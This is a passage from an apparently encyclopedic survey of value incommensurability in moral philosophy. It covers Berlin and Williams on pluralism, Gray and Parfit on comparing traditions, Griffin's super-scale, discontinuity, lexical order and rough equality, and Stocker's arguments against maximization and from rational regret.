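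Berlin says such judgments depend on our vision of "what constitutes a fulfilled human life". He probably did not think of a fulfilled life as an amount of one thing, since he denies that "some single formula" could harmonize human ends. "A fulfilled life" can also name the respect in which we compare liberty and knowledge, which Chang calls a covering value. The phrase could sound monist because, if a fulfilled life were a single value from which liberty and knowledge got their worth, Berlin would be a pluralist only at the level of everyday choice.

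Berlin does not explain how to get from the vision to the judgment. When liberty conflicts with another value, he writes, one of them has to yield, "not always for reasons which can be clearly stated, let alone generalized into rules", but people must still find a practical compromise. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he similarly writes that we can balance claims and set priorities, though none of these priorities is final. He suspects that utilitarian solutions are sometimes wrong but more often do good.

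Berlin defends a minimum of liberty that no authority may invade and that he does not trade for other goods. His examples of invasion are declaring people guilty without trial and punishing them under a retroactive law. Suppose the minimum is 2 points of liberty. An option with 1 point is then ruled out however much equality it brings, while options with 2 and 3 points are weighed against each other in the ordinary way. This arrangement does not require liberty and equality to be the same kind of thing, or to be incomparable.

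### Williams's four readings

Williams admired Berlin's pluralism and tried to make it more exact. In *Conflicts of values* (1981, first published in 1979), he credits Berlin with insisting that values conflict and are irreducible, so that nobody could end all conflict between them without losing something of value. He then distinguishes four things people might mean by calling values incommensurable, from weakest to strongest. The table compares them with the position that Berlin's own writings suggest.

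| Reading | What it rules out | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| No one currency settles every conflict | Measuring every option by, say, pleasure | Accepts |
| In some conflicts, no independent third value settles the matter | An umpire for every conflict, as Mill wanted | Probably accepts |
| In some conflicts, no value at all settles the matter rationally, not even one of those in conflict | A reasoned answer in every case | Unclear |
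| Nobody can ever settle a conflict of values rationally | A reasoned answer in any case | Rejects |

The first two readings are compatible with a complete ranking. The town council that pays extra for a handsome bridge uses neither a common currency nor a third value. If councils could make every such decision correctly, every pair of options would have a ranking.

The reading on which some conflicts have no rational answer comes closer to incomparability but doesn't imply it. Two exactly equal options are comparable, but their values give us no reason to choose one over the other. Incomparability also requires that in some unsettled cases the options are neither equal nor related in any other positive way.

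One easy case refutes the strongest reading. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee passes a drowning child on the way. Keeping a promise and saving a life are different values, and they conflict here, but the person has more reason to save the child than to arrive on time.

### The reply to Crowder

In 1994 the political theorist George Crowder argued that pluralism gives no support to liberalism. Part of his argument was that pluralists must regard choices between incommensurable values as "underdetermined by reason". If I choose loyalty over justice, I can give reasons for loyalty, but they don't show that I should choose it over justice. At one point Crowder wrote that I must then rely on my own preferences and desires.

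Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, replied that their critic had confused two views. The first, which they call obviously true, is that reason does not require any one value to prevail over another in all cases. The second, which they call obviously false, is that in each particular case there is nothing reasonable to say about which value should prevail.

Suppose an official discovers that an old friend has parked illegally, and later that the friend has embezzled from a pension fund. Loyalty may be a good enough reason to ignore the parking but not the embezzlement. Always putting justice first or always putting loyalty first would give the wrong answer in one of the cases, but each case still has an answer that reasonable people could discuss and might agree on.

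This example does not rule out a common scale. If the claim of loyalty is worth 4 in both cases, and the injustice is worth 1 for the parking and 10 for the embezzlement, subtraction gives both of the official's decisions. Berlin and Williams need the stronger claim that the same amount of justice can count for more in one setting than in another. They write that a value may have more weight in some circumstances than in others, but the official's two decisions would be the same whether or not this is true.

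They call values incommensurable if there is neither a common currency nor any other "determinate and general procedure" for resolving conflicts between them, such as a rule that always puts one value first. By this definition, Ross's ranking of virtue above pleasure would make the two commensurable, though they have no common unit. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wiggins calls two values incommensurable when there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all the situations where both matter.

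Berlin and Williams question why a judgment that loyalty matters more in a particular case should be less rational than a rule that justice always takes priority. They argue that people who agree in their judgments of importance will agree about cases, just as people who agree on a rule will agree about the cases it covers. People who disagree about the cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. They concede that simple public rules work better for some purposes, especially in public policy. But someone still has to decide which matters to leave to rules, and they think no mechanical procedure can decide that.

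This is a good answer to anyone who trusts rules but distrusts judgment. It is less effective against someone who distrusts both, because it shows that judgment is at least as defensible as rules without showing that either is rational. It also doesn't supply the systematic principles Sidgwick asked for, since Berlin and Williams think practical reason doesn't need to aim at a complete system.

They also leave room for a position between the two they describe. Reason might settle the parking case and the embezzlement case but not some third case that falls between them. The reply denies only that reason fails in *every* case, so it rejects Williams's strongest reading without committing Berlin for or against the one before it.

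### Gray's reading and Parfit's objection

Gray's book *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) puts incomparability at the centre of Berlin's thought. According to a review in Reason, *What's the Big Idea?*, Gray reads Berlin as holding that ultimate values are objective and diverse, that people often cannot combine them, and that they are sometimes "incomparable by any rational measure". People must then make radical choices, for which they have no decisive reasons.

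It is not clear how far Gray takes this. According to Crowder (1998), in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, Gray holds that nobody can rank incommensurable values rationally "except in particular cases". With that exception, Gray could agree with Berlin and Williams about the official and the embezzler, and would disagree with them about general rankings, such as the claim that liberal societies are better than others. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Gray overstates Berlin's argument at first and gives a more balanced account later. According to Times Higher Education's *Singular praise for a pluralist*, Gray concedes that Berlin might hesitate to accept his reading.

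Gray recognizes that incomparability needs its own argument. In a passage that Mises Review quotes, he allows that a pluralist can accept that goods are many and often cannot be combined while denying "their rational incomparability". The reviewer gives the example of someone who thinks that freedom conflicts with aid to the poor but outranks it. He complains that Gray dismisses this pluralism as less interesting without refuting it. Gray suggests at one point that incomparability is "given in our experience", but the reviewer doubts that it could be. People do try at length to rank two careers or two policies and fail, but they would have the same experience if there were a ranking they could not discover.

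In an earlier statement of his interpretation, Gray had claimed that incommensurability rules out progress or decline from one tradition to another. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) objected in *Isaiah Berlin*, a piece in the *Times Literary Supplement*, that Gray was confusing the lack of a precise scale with the lack of any comparison. Two great artists from different traditions may be in the same league, although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Parfit calls them imprecisely equal, and both can still be better than a minor artist.

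Rembrandt and the Japanese poet Bashō might be such a pair. No unit measures paintings against haiku, but no unit measures Rembrandt's paintings against greeting card verses either, and Rembrandt is clearly a greater artist than the people who write those verses. So the lack of a common unit can't be the reason we are unable to rank him against Bashō. If imprecise equality is a positive relation of value, as parity is for Chang, then Rembrandt and Bashō are comparable.

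Parfit's objection shows that the lack of a precise scale does not rule out comparison, but it leaves open whether every pair of values or traditions is comparable. Gray could still find another reason to think that some are not.

Part of the dispute may arise because Berlin often wrote about two subjects at once. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, distinguishes a theory about the values that compete in a person's choices from a theory about whole societies and their ways of life, and argues that Berlin and his followers keep treating them as one. Gray's claim about traditions belongs to the theory about societies, and the conflict between loyalty and justice to the theory about choices. Someone could think that the official has a right answer and also that there is no general answer to whether Renaissance Florence was better than classical Athens. Bourke rejects the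 reading of Berlin as a believer in incomparability because incomparability would make practical reasoning impossible, and he thinks people plainly do reason about what to do, using reasons specific to the situation.

Steven Lukes also opposed Gray's picture of Berlin. Gray describes the Enlightenment project as the hope for a universal civilization based on a rational morality. In *The Singular and the Plural*, Lukes (1994) denies that Berlin's work shows this project to be doomed and argues that Berlin's work has helped set the project's agenda for contemporary liberals. That would be hard to believe if Berlin had thought that reason could give no guidance when values conflict.

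Crowder, however, thinks that Berlin more typically held that reason cannot resolve conflicts between incommensurable values, which would make Berlin's reply with Williams untypical. The remark about reasons that people cannot always state clearly gives Crowder some support, as does Berlin's statement that clear-cut and certain answers are impossible "not merely in practice but in principle". But an answer can be correct without being certain. Berlin also compared liberty with education and medicine in 1958, so he did not start comparing values in order to answer Crowder.

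### Whether Berlin infers incomparability from plurality

Berlin treated incommensurability and incompatibility as separate problems. In a remark quoted in UnHerd (2019), he says he has long thought "the incommensurability, and still more the incompatibility, of some values" central to ethics and politics. The UnHerd article explains incommensurable values as ones that cannot be directly compared or ranked, but Berlin's remark does not commit him to that.

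In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin argues that if human ends are many, and not all of them are compatible in principle, then people can never wholly eliminate conflict and tragedy. The second premise is needed because many ends might have turned out to be compatible. The conclusion leaves open whether some resolutions of a conflict are better than others.

Berlin argues separately that values have no single scale, using the slide rule and the appeal to experience. The slide rule argument is weak, and experience mostly shows that people manage without a scale. He does not argue that values in general are incomparable, and he could hardly have done so while judging that ignorance is worse than compulsory schooling. He may have believed that a few conflicts have no rational answer, in which case his view amounts to a partial ranking.

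## Griffin: one ranking without one underlying value (1977 to 2000)

Berlin thought people could judge ignorance worse than compulsory schooling by considering what makes a human life fulfilled, but he did not explain how considering this leads to that judgment. James Griffin, White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford until 2000, proposed an explanation. He wanted to keep the utilitarians' comparisons of greater and lesser well-being but drop their assumption that well-being consists of one kind of thing.

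Griffin discussed incommensurability in the article "Are There Incommensurable Values?" (1977) and used the same title for the fifth chapter of his main book, *Well-Being* (1986). He returned to it in "Incommensurability: What's the Problem?" (1997) and in replies to his critics (2000). Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *Comparability of Values, Rough Equality, and Vagueness* (2000), finds the 1997 essay's picture of incommensurability much the same as the book's. Griffin's later additions mostly concern pairs of options that people find they cannot rank.

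### Ranking first, quantity second

Griffin's argument is about *prudential value*, which is whatever makes a life good for the person living it. He thinks well-being consists in the fulfilment of informed desires, which are roughly the desires people have when they understand what they are choosing between. Informed people want accomplishment, understanding, close relationships and enjoyment, and they want each for its own features. A monist would look for a further value that all of these contain in different amounts. Griffin calls this a *super-value* and argues that a ranking doesn't need one:

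1. An informed person can compare particular amounts of different goods by considering what each is like. A novelist might compare a year spent finishing a book with a year spent near an old friend who is ill.
2. She can regard one of the years as worth more to her life, which is a stronger judgment than merely choosing it.
3. Many judgments of this kind put the possible years in order.
4. To say that one year brings "more" well-being than another is to say that it comes higher in the order.
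5. So goods with no single value in common can still have a single scale, which Griffin calls a *super-scale*.

The first step is to compare amounts of goods rather than goods in the abstract. Asking whether friendship is better than accomplishment is like asking whether wood is heavier than iron, when a log outweighs a nail but an anvil outweighs a twig. Similarly, a lifelong friendship may be worth more than winning a local chess tournament, and writing a great novel may be worth more than a casual acquaintance.

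Bentham measures the pleasure in each option and then ranks the options by their totals, whereas Griffin starts with the ranking and defines the quantities from it. Chess federations do something similar when they calculate players' ratings from the results of games. A cautious player and a reckless one can both be rated 2,000 without anyone having to find a quality that caution and recklessness share.

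A ranking gives only an order. If the novelist ranks three possible years A, B and C, from best to worst, we need further rankings to find how far apart they are in value. One standard method, which doesn't depend on Griffin's theory, uses gambles. If she ranks B equal to an even chance of A or C, then B is halfway between them. If she ranks B equal to a 90 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance of C, then B is nine-tenths of the way from C to A. A consistent set of such rankings yields a cardinal scale without anyone measuring a common ingredient. But someone who can say which of two years is worth more may not be able to make these much more demanding comparisons.

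(Elinor Mason points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "worth to one's life" could turn out to be the very super-value that Griffin says he can do without.)

### Five meanings of incommensurability

In their introduction to the collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz find five possible meanings of "incommensurable values" in Griffin's chapter. The table's last column adds whether each meaning allows a complete ranking.

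| Name | Meaning | Complete ranking possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | There are several irreducible values | Yes |
| Weighting | Goods share a scale only once we give them weights | Yes |
| Discontinuity | Enough of one good outranks any amount of another | Yes |
| Trumping | Any amount of one good outranks any amount of another | Yes |
| Incomparability | Neither is more valuable, and they are not equally valuable | No |

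The rule that a point of knowledge counts for two points of friendship is an example of weighting. Trumping and discontinuity, by contrast, seem to describe goods too different to share a scale. But people who feel that no amount of money could be worth as much as a child's life are ranking the life above the money, even though they may call the two incomparable.

### Discontinuity

We usually assume that enough of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. If we keep adding days in Copenhagen, the person will probably prefer the longer holiday eventually. Philosophers call this the Archimedean property, after a property of numbers. Any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number if we add it to itself enough times.

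Griffin thought that prudential values sometimes lack this property. He found it plausible that fifty years with satisfying relationships, appreciation of beauty and a chance to accomplish something outrank any number of years barely worth living. Parfit had the same reaction to a choice between a "Century of Ecstasy" and a "Drab Eternity", an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thought each day of the eternity would be worth living, but the century would still be the better life.

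A simple formula can represent a ranking like this. Let *a* be the amount of the higher good in a life and *b* the amount of the lower good, and rank lives by

V = *a* + *b*/(1 + *b*).

| Amount of *a* | Amount of *b* | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

However large *b* becomes, *b*/(1 + *b*) stays below 1, so one unit of *a* outranks any amount of *b*. But half a unit of *a* ranks equal to one unit of *b* and below two units, which score about 0.67. The ranking therefore has discontinuity without trumping. The two goods can be as different as we like, more of either always improves a life, and any two lives have a definite order.

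The formula represents only the order. In the table, the ninth unit of *b* raises V by much less than the first, but we can't conclude that it is worth less. Replacing every V with its cube would change the gaps between the numbers but not the ranking. Griffin said explicitly that discontinuity does not depend on the lower good becoming less valuable as we get more of it. People do tire of potatoes, but he thought that even a good whose value stays constant might never add up to some other value.

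Griffin also used "discontinuity" for cases where, once we have enough of one good, any amount of a second outranks any further amount of the first. For someone who has slept for nine hours, any amount of good conversation might outrank more sleep. The formula doesn't represent such a case, because some further amount of *b* always outranks a small enough amount of *a*. A rule with a threshold would represent it, such as one that compares lives by sleep until both have nine hours, then by conversation, and then by any extra sleep.

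### Whether the lower good can keep its value

Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Griffin's claim about constant value cannot be right if values add up in the ordinary way. Under the formula, half a unit of *a* ranks equal to one unit of *b*. If the goods had constant values, a life with one unit of *a* would stay equally good if we replaced each half with a unit of *b*. But one unit of *a* scores 1, while two units of *b* score only 0.67.

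Jensen's proof generalizes the example. It assumes what he calls Independence, the principle that replacing part of a life with something at least as good always leaves the whole at least as good. If some number of units of *b* can match a small amount of *a*, then a large enough number can match any amount of *a*, because each small amount can be replaced in turn. So under Independence, discontinuity, where enough of *a* outranks every amount of *b*, implies trumping, where even the smallest amount of *a* does.

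Anyone who wants discontinuity without trumping must therefore give up Independence. Jensen also proves that if we then assign numbers to the options, the numbers for larger and larger amounts of the lower good must stay below some limit, as they stay below 1 in the formula. Griffin can still rank the fifty good years first, but he cannot also hold that each additional drab year contributes the same amount to the value of a life, if "amount" means something we can add. He could reply that on his view the ranking defines the amounts, so there is no prior fact about how much each year contributes. But then it is unclear what he meant by saying that the lower good's value remains constant.

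A second difficulty comes from long chains of small steps. Suppose the first life in a chain lasts fifty years at a very high level of well-being, level 100. A life twice as long at level 99 seems better, one twice as long again at level 98 seems better still, and so on down to level 1. If every step is an improvement, the enormously long life at level 1 is the best of all, which Griffin and Parfit deny. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that anyone who agrees with them must accept that, somewhere in the chain, enough years at one level are better than any number of years at a slightly lower level.

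In a note about populations, which raise the same question, Griffin suggested where this might happen. Parfit had argued that, on many views, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Griffin replied that we might stop the series of small steps towards this conclusion at the point where people lose their capacities for beauty, love and accomplishment. If people at well-being level 40 can still love someone and people at level 39 cannot, the step between them isn't small. A pluralist can give this reply, but a hedonist for whom the levels differ only in intensity of pleasure cannot. The reply is less convincing if the capacities fade gradually.

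Even then, no step has to bring a large loss of value. Suppose that *n* years at level *L* have a value of 10*L* × *n*/(*n* + 50). Fifty years at level 100 are then worth 500, while a life at level 49 is always worth less than 490, however long it lasts. If we double the length and drop one level at each step, the lives get better for six steps, from 500 to about 925, and then slightly worse with each later step. Enough years at level 40 (1,950 of them) outrank any number at level 39, but only because the limit for level 40 is 400 and the limit for level 39 is 390. According to Jensen, Rabinowicz can accept results of this kind, whereas Arrhenius counts them against the idea that one good is superior to another. Simon Knutsson calls a good "lexically better" when its limit is higher, but acknowledges that others would reserve the phrase for a deeper difference.

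Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that someone who ranks lives or populations this way can still try to bring about the best outcome. That person only has to give up the assumption that enough of any good thing outweighs any given amount of something better.

### Trumping and lexical order

Trumping ranks goods as Ross ranked virtue and pleasure, with the lower good only breaking ties. Philosophers call such an order *lexical* because dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the second. Griffin thought discontinuity more plausible than trumping, perhaps for the same reason that most critics reject Ross's ranking.

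If both goods come only in whole units, the formula V = *a* + *b*/(1 + *b*) gives a lexical order. A life with one unit of *a* scores less than 2, however much *b* it contains, and a life with two units of *a* scores at least 2. More generally, real numbers can represent any ranking with countably many ranks, meaning no more ranks than there are whole numbers.

When the goods vary continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent the lexical order, even though it is a complete ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu gave this example in 1954. Suppose there were such a function, U. For every amount of *a*, a life with one unit of *b* ranks above a life with none, so there is a gap between U(*a*, 0) and U(*a*, 1). Gaps for different amounts of *a* cannot overlap, because any life with more *a* ranks above every life with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, so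 each amount of *a* would have its own fraction. But the amounts of *a* are real numbers, and Georg Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than fractions, so U cannot exist.

Trumping with continuous amounts is a better example of ranking without measurement than the side and diagonal of a square, since real numbers do measure those two lengths. No assignment of real numbers to options preserves this lexical order, yet for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A person can apply the ranking by comparing the amounts of the trumping value and, if those are equal, the amounts of the other value. The lack of a single numerical scale therefore does not imply the lack of a ranking.

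### Rough equality

Neither formula helps with pairs of options that nobody can put in order. Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a literary prize with three candidates, two poets and a novelist. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. As in the small improvement argument, the First Poet and the Novelist are then not exactly equal. They may be only roughly equal, and so may the Second Poet and the Novelist.

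Griffin also used the idea of rough equality, which does not mean that the difference is small or the choice unimportant. We could represent it by scoring the First Poet 50, the Second Poet 52 and the Novelist 50, and requiring a difference of at least 5 before calling a poet better than a novelist or the reverse. Two poets need no margin, because the judges can compare them on the same points. The Second Poet is then better than the First, and both are roughly equal to the Novelist. If the Second Poet had scored 56, he would have been better than both the others.

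Exact equality cannot behave like this. Two sticks that are each exactly as long as a third are as long as each other, but two poets can each be roughly equal to the Novelist without being equal to each other. A ranking that includes rough equalities is therefore not complete. Griffin nevertheless counted roughly equal options as comparable. He told Qizilbash that he often used "equal to" in a sense that includes rough equality, and in his later work he objected that one of Raz's definitions of incomparability in fact describes rough equality. So Griffin could call a pair comparable that Raz calls incomparable.

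The disagreement is partly about words. But the judges know that the Novelist and the First Poet, like Rembrandt and Bashō, are both far better than a minor writer, and that a large enough improvement in either would make that one the winner. They would not know this if the two were incomparable, and rough equality is meant to capture this kind of knowledge.

### Vagueness

Griffin thought apparent cases of incomparability were better understood as vagueness. "Worth more" may lack a sharp boundary, as "bald" does. If so, there are years for which it is neither true nor false that the novelist would do better to finish her book.

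The earlier example of friendship and knowledge shows how this might work. Option A outscores B when *w*, the weight of knowledge relative to friendship, is below 1, and A-plus outscores B when *w* is below 2. Suppose that the meaning of "worth more" only limits *w* to between 0.8 and 1.3. Whether A is better than B is then indeterminate, because A outscores B at some permitted weights but not at others. A-plus is definitely better than B, because it outscores B at every permitted weight. If the permitted weights run from 0.5 to 2.5, even A-plus is not definitely better than B.

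John Broome, who also thinks these cases involve vagueness, thought Griffin considered the range narrow and not very important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome objected that nothing about vagueness makes it narrow or unimportant. He is right on the numbers above, because both ranges are equally good examples of vagueness, and in the second a person choosing between A-plus and B gets no definite answer from the scale.

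Broome also tried to show that vagueness rules out incomparability. He imagines a musical career and a line of legal careers that runs from terrible to excellent. Careers in the middle zone are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the musical one. If these were cases of incomparability, it would be false that law is better and false that music is better. But the zone presumably has vague edges. Near its upper edge there would be a legal career for which it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that law is better. By Broome's "collapsing principle", if it is false that music is better and not false that law is better, then it is true that law is better. This contradicts the assumption that it is neither true nor false that law is better. He concludes that the zone contains only vagueness.

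The whole argument depends on the collapsing principle, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples. In *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), Rabinowicz models value relations in a way that allows both vagueness and several types of incommensurability. Broome defended his view again in *Incommensurateness is vagueness* (2022) and called two of his general arguments inconclusive.

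Griffin's own position by 1997 was more modest. He wrote that if some hard cases are not clearly comparable, then for the same reason they are not clearly incomparable either. This shifts the burden of proof to those who infer incomparability from a failure to rank. But defenders of the super-scale cannot assume that a ranking exists, so the remark answers an objection to Griffin's view without giving evidence for it.

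### Irreplaceable losses

People often call a loss incomparable when they mean that what they lost is irreplaceable. Griffin distinguished the two ideas, much as Berlin did when he wrote that a gain may compensate for a loss of liberty without undoing it. A man whose house is on fire might have time to save either a neighbour's child or the only letters he has from his dead mother. The letters are irreplaceable, but they are plainly less important than the child.

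The confusion comes from assuming that when one option ranks higher, what we gain by choosing it must cancel what we lose. If that were true, the man's lasting grief would be evidence that the two options have no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some writers explain uncancelled losses by denying that the options have a true ranking, but that many commentators question the assumption. A refund cancels a loss of money because both are money. A ranking does not require the gain to cancel the loss in this way, and on Griffin's account it could hardly require it, since he ranks goods that differ in kind.

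An irreplaceable thing can rank high as well as low. A woman who would not give up her sister for any amount of money ranks her sister above the money, perhaps partly because no other sister could take her place. Knowing that something is irreplaceable helps us predict what kind of loss to expect, but we have to consider the options themselves to find out which is better.

### Whether making a ranking makes it correct

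Griffin's argument begins with the fact that people rank different goods. But this does not show that their rankings are correct, since people also rank each other by star sign. Griffin requires that people regard the higher-ranked option as *worth more*, which excludes choices made without a ranking, such as tossing a coin between two jobs. Still, a person can sincerely regard something as worth more and be mistaken.

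If informed desires *create* prudential value, informed people cannot be mistaken in this way. Whatever the novelist ranks higher when she is informed is worth more to her. But "informed" is hard to define. If it means only that she knows the ordinary facts, such as how long her friend has to live and how good the book will be, she might know them all and still prefer to spend the year counting the bricks in her street. If it means that she also appreciates what is worth wanting, her ranking is correct because she is responding to values that do not depend on her desires. Griffin saw the danger that desire accounts become plausible only by "ceasing to be desire accounts". He answered that desire and understanding cannot be separated and that neither comes first, since to see something as an accomplishment that gives substance to a life is already to want it.

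This may accurately describe how people come to value things, but it gives no guidance when informed people disagree. If one novelist ranks the book first and another ranks the friend first, both may be right, because the same year may be worth different amounts in different lives. But two people can't both be right about Parfit's Drab Eternity if one thinks that a long enough life of muzak would be best for anyone and the other thinks that it never could be. Mill's appeal to experienced judges gives no guidance on such disagreements either.

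Judgments that *no* amount of one good could outweigh another may also be mistaken because people tend not to respond in proportion to large numbers, which psychologists call scope neglect. When we try to imagine a billion years of mild enjoyment, we probably imagine something like a long afternoon. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* defends similar judgments about suffering. It argues that even if scope neglect strongly affects how we compare extreme suffering with many cases of mild discomfort, we don't necessarily underestimate the mild discomfort overall. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that scope neglect refutes discontinuity. But Griffin's evidence for discontinuity is that informed people rank in this way, so he needs a reason to think that they have understood the numbers.

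His argument is also harder to apply to choices that affect more than one person's life. A town choosing between a theatre and a hospital would have to decide whose life "worth to one's life" refers to. Boot (2017) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's worry that there seems to be "no scale" for measuring what different kinds of policy contribute to the common good. Mason makes a related point about using prudential value to settle conflicts between other values. If we can't say whether *Guernica* is a greater work than *War and Peace*, we might reasonably hang a print of the painting because we enjoy it more, but she thinks it would be frivolous to settle a moral conflict this way.

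These objections count against trusting every ranking that informed people make, and against extending the super-scale to every conflict. They are weaker against Griffin's claim that a super-scale does not require a super-value. To show that plural goods can be ranked at all, he needs only some correct rankings, and some are hard to doubt. Forty years of close friendship are worth more to almost anyone than knowing the order of the stations on a railway line they will never use. Anyone who accepts that judgment and thinks friendship and knowledge are irreducibly different already believes that some plural goods can be ranked. To defend a scale that covers every pair of options, Griffin would also have to show that the hard cases have answers, and his remarks on vagueness and rough equality suggest that he did not expect all of them to have exact ones.

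## Stocker: comparing plural values, and the dispute over regret

Michael Stocker, a moral philosopher at Syracuse University, agreed with Griffin that people can compare goods that have no single value in common. He also thought we should not try to maximize the good. He defended both views in the book *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990) and the essay "Abstract and Concrete Value: Plurality, Conflict, and Maximization" (1997). Many opponents of maximizing rely on the claim that goods cannot be ranked, but Stocker needed a different argument because he thought such goods could be compared.

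Stocker uses "plural" and "incommensurable" almost interchangeably, which can obscure his view that we can compare plural values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, he uses "incommensurable" for things that we can rank but cannot measure on a cardinal scale.

### A day at the beach

Stocker imagines choosing between lying on a beach for pleasure and discussing philosophy for understanding. We can often easily say which would make for a more pleasing day, or a day better spent, even though it may seem a mystery how anyone could compare the two directly. Stocker calls a heading like "a pleasing day" a *higher-level synthesizing category*.

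Someone who has spent all week at a philosophy conference would probably have a better day at the beach, and someone who has spent all week at the beach might prefer to discuss philosophy. A fixed exchange rate, such as one hour of discussion for every hour and a half of sun, would favor discussion in both cases. Judging the whole day lets the value of each activity depend on what the person has been doing. The example describes a way to compare two goods without first measuring either, but it does not refute monism, because a hedonist can reach the same verdicts by saying that the thirtieth hour of philosophy gives less pleasure than the first.

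Stocker says that the lower goods are *constitutive* means to the higher category. The first movement of a concert is a constitutive means to the concert because it is part of it, whereas a ticket is an ordinary means that only gets us in. An hour in the sun is likewise part of a pleasing day. Stocker takes goodness itself to be just the highest synthesizing category.

Stocker insists that a category such as a good life is not a unitary value. He could still sound like a monist who believes in one value, goodness, but he would be what Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a monist in name only. Chang's covering values serve much the same purpose as his categories, and critics have asked whether either reintroduces a single value.

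Another difficulty is that the headings can disagree. The beach might make the day more pleasing, while the discussion might make it better spent. We could then move to a higher category and ask which day would be better overall, but that is close to the question we started with. Stocker doesn't explain how much weight each part of a category has. He thinks he doesn't need to, because he regards the belief that rational judgment must be quantitative as a philosophical prejudice. An editor can reasonably judge that one ending suits a novel better than another without measuring how well each one suits it.

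Stocker thinks plural values can be compared rationally, mainly because people do compare them. As with Griffin's informed rankings, this supports his view only if some of the comparisons are correct, as some surely are.

### Comparison without maximization

Stocker argues against making it a general aim to choose the best option. His first objection is that goods with no common unit have no greatest amount. Chang replies that maximization requires comparability but does not seem to require precise measurement. If she is right, the objection applies to Bentham, who added up amounts, but not to everyone who tries to choose the highest-ranked option.

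Stocker's 1997 essay contains a further complaint. According to Chang, Stocker thinks that once we recognize incommensurability we should adopt a "concrete" conception of value, and that traditional ethics, which is abstract and concerned with guiding action, is wrongheaded. A holiday considered abstractly has only a rank, such as better than the alternatives, while the same holiday considered concretely is a week of walking in the hills with a brother, or of looking at mosaics alone in Ravenna. Someone who knows only that a friend took the best holiday available doesn't know what was good about it. A woman who visits her brother because the visit ranks highest among her options for Saturday seems to care about the ranking when she should care about her brother.

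This is a fair criticism of her motives, but a maximizer can accept it. As Mason explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly distinguish a criterion of right action from a procedure for making decisions. A maximizer may hold that the best visit is the right one to make, and also that people choose better visits when they think about their brothers rather than rankings.

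Stocker's other objection is about what a good life requires. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Satisficing and Salience* (2009), he writes that maximizers think "the absence of any attainable good is, as such, bad", so that a life without it is lacking something. He disagrees, largely because of what it would be like to regret every such absence. He associates such regret with narcissistic and grandiose people, and with people who are too driven and too hard on themselves. If a couple loved their week in Lisbon but spent the flight home regretting that Porto would have been slightly better, the fault would be in them rather than in the holiday.

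*Satisficing and Salience* replies that this does not show that the maximizer's claim is false. Regretting every missing good might be bad for us, or even inappropriate, although each absence is bad. Similarly, nobody should grieve over every death reported in the newspaper, but each of those deaths may be bad. Stocker could answer that if an absence is never worth regretting, calling it bad adds nothing. But he would have to show that it is never worth regretting, and the couple's behaviour shows only that they regret it too much.

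This second objection, whether or not it succeeds, does not depend on pluralism or on the lack of a common unit. Suppose pleasure is the only good, and Lisbon scores 80 and Porto 85. A hedonist could rank Porto higher and still deny that a holiday worth 80 lacks anything. We can therefore reject maximization while accepting a complete ranking with exact amounts. Someone who accepts Stocker's pluralism but finds neither objection convincing can also aim at the highest-ranked option.

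### The regret argument

Stocker also argues that values are plural by appealing to the regret we can feel about giving up a worse option for a better one. Johnson (1996) explains why this regret is puzzling. Suppose we take the most pleasant holiday we can. Choosing a less pleasant one would have been irrational, so if we regret not having chosen it, we seem to regret not having been irrational. Yet a little regret about the other place seems reasonable. Stocker thinks this is because the holiday we gave up offered a different kind of good.

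The argument, which Bernard Williams also made in a similar form, has three premises:

1. After choosing the better option, we can rationally regret the other only if it offered something good that the better one lacks.
2. If there is only one value, the better option lacks nothing good that the other offered.
3. Regret of this kind is sometimes rational.
4. So there is more than one value.

Money illustrates the second premise. Someone who takes £10 instead of £5 has no reason to miss the £5. Stocker thinks that if pleasure were the only value, someone who gave up a smaller pleasure for a larger one would likewise have no reason to miss the smaller one. He writes that the better option "lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser".

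Stocker (1996) does not think that all regret requires plural values. His argument covers only cases in which a person rationally regrets doing one thing rather than another, could have done the other thing, and believes that she should do what she did. A monist can still regret that the best available option was not better, or that she cannot give a friend more of something good.

Stocker can consistently call some regret for forgone goods rational and criticize people who regret every forgone good, because regret can be reasonable without being required. The couple on the flight from Lisbon can reasonably feel a brief pang about Porto, but another couple who felt none would not be making a mistake.

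### Hurka's reply

Thomas Hurka, himself a pluralist, attacked the second premise in "Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret" (1996). He argued that even if there is only one value, a better option can lack something good, because it can lack a particular *instance* of that value. In his main example, we can give five units of pleasure to one person, A, or ten to another, B. Giving ten to B is better, but A then gets none.

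Hurka (1996) lists two more types of case, one in which the pleasures come at different times and one in which they feel different. The table uses his numbers for all of them and adds a case in which the smaller pleasure is part of the larger one.

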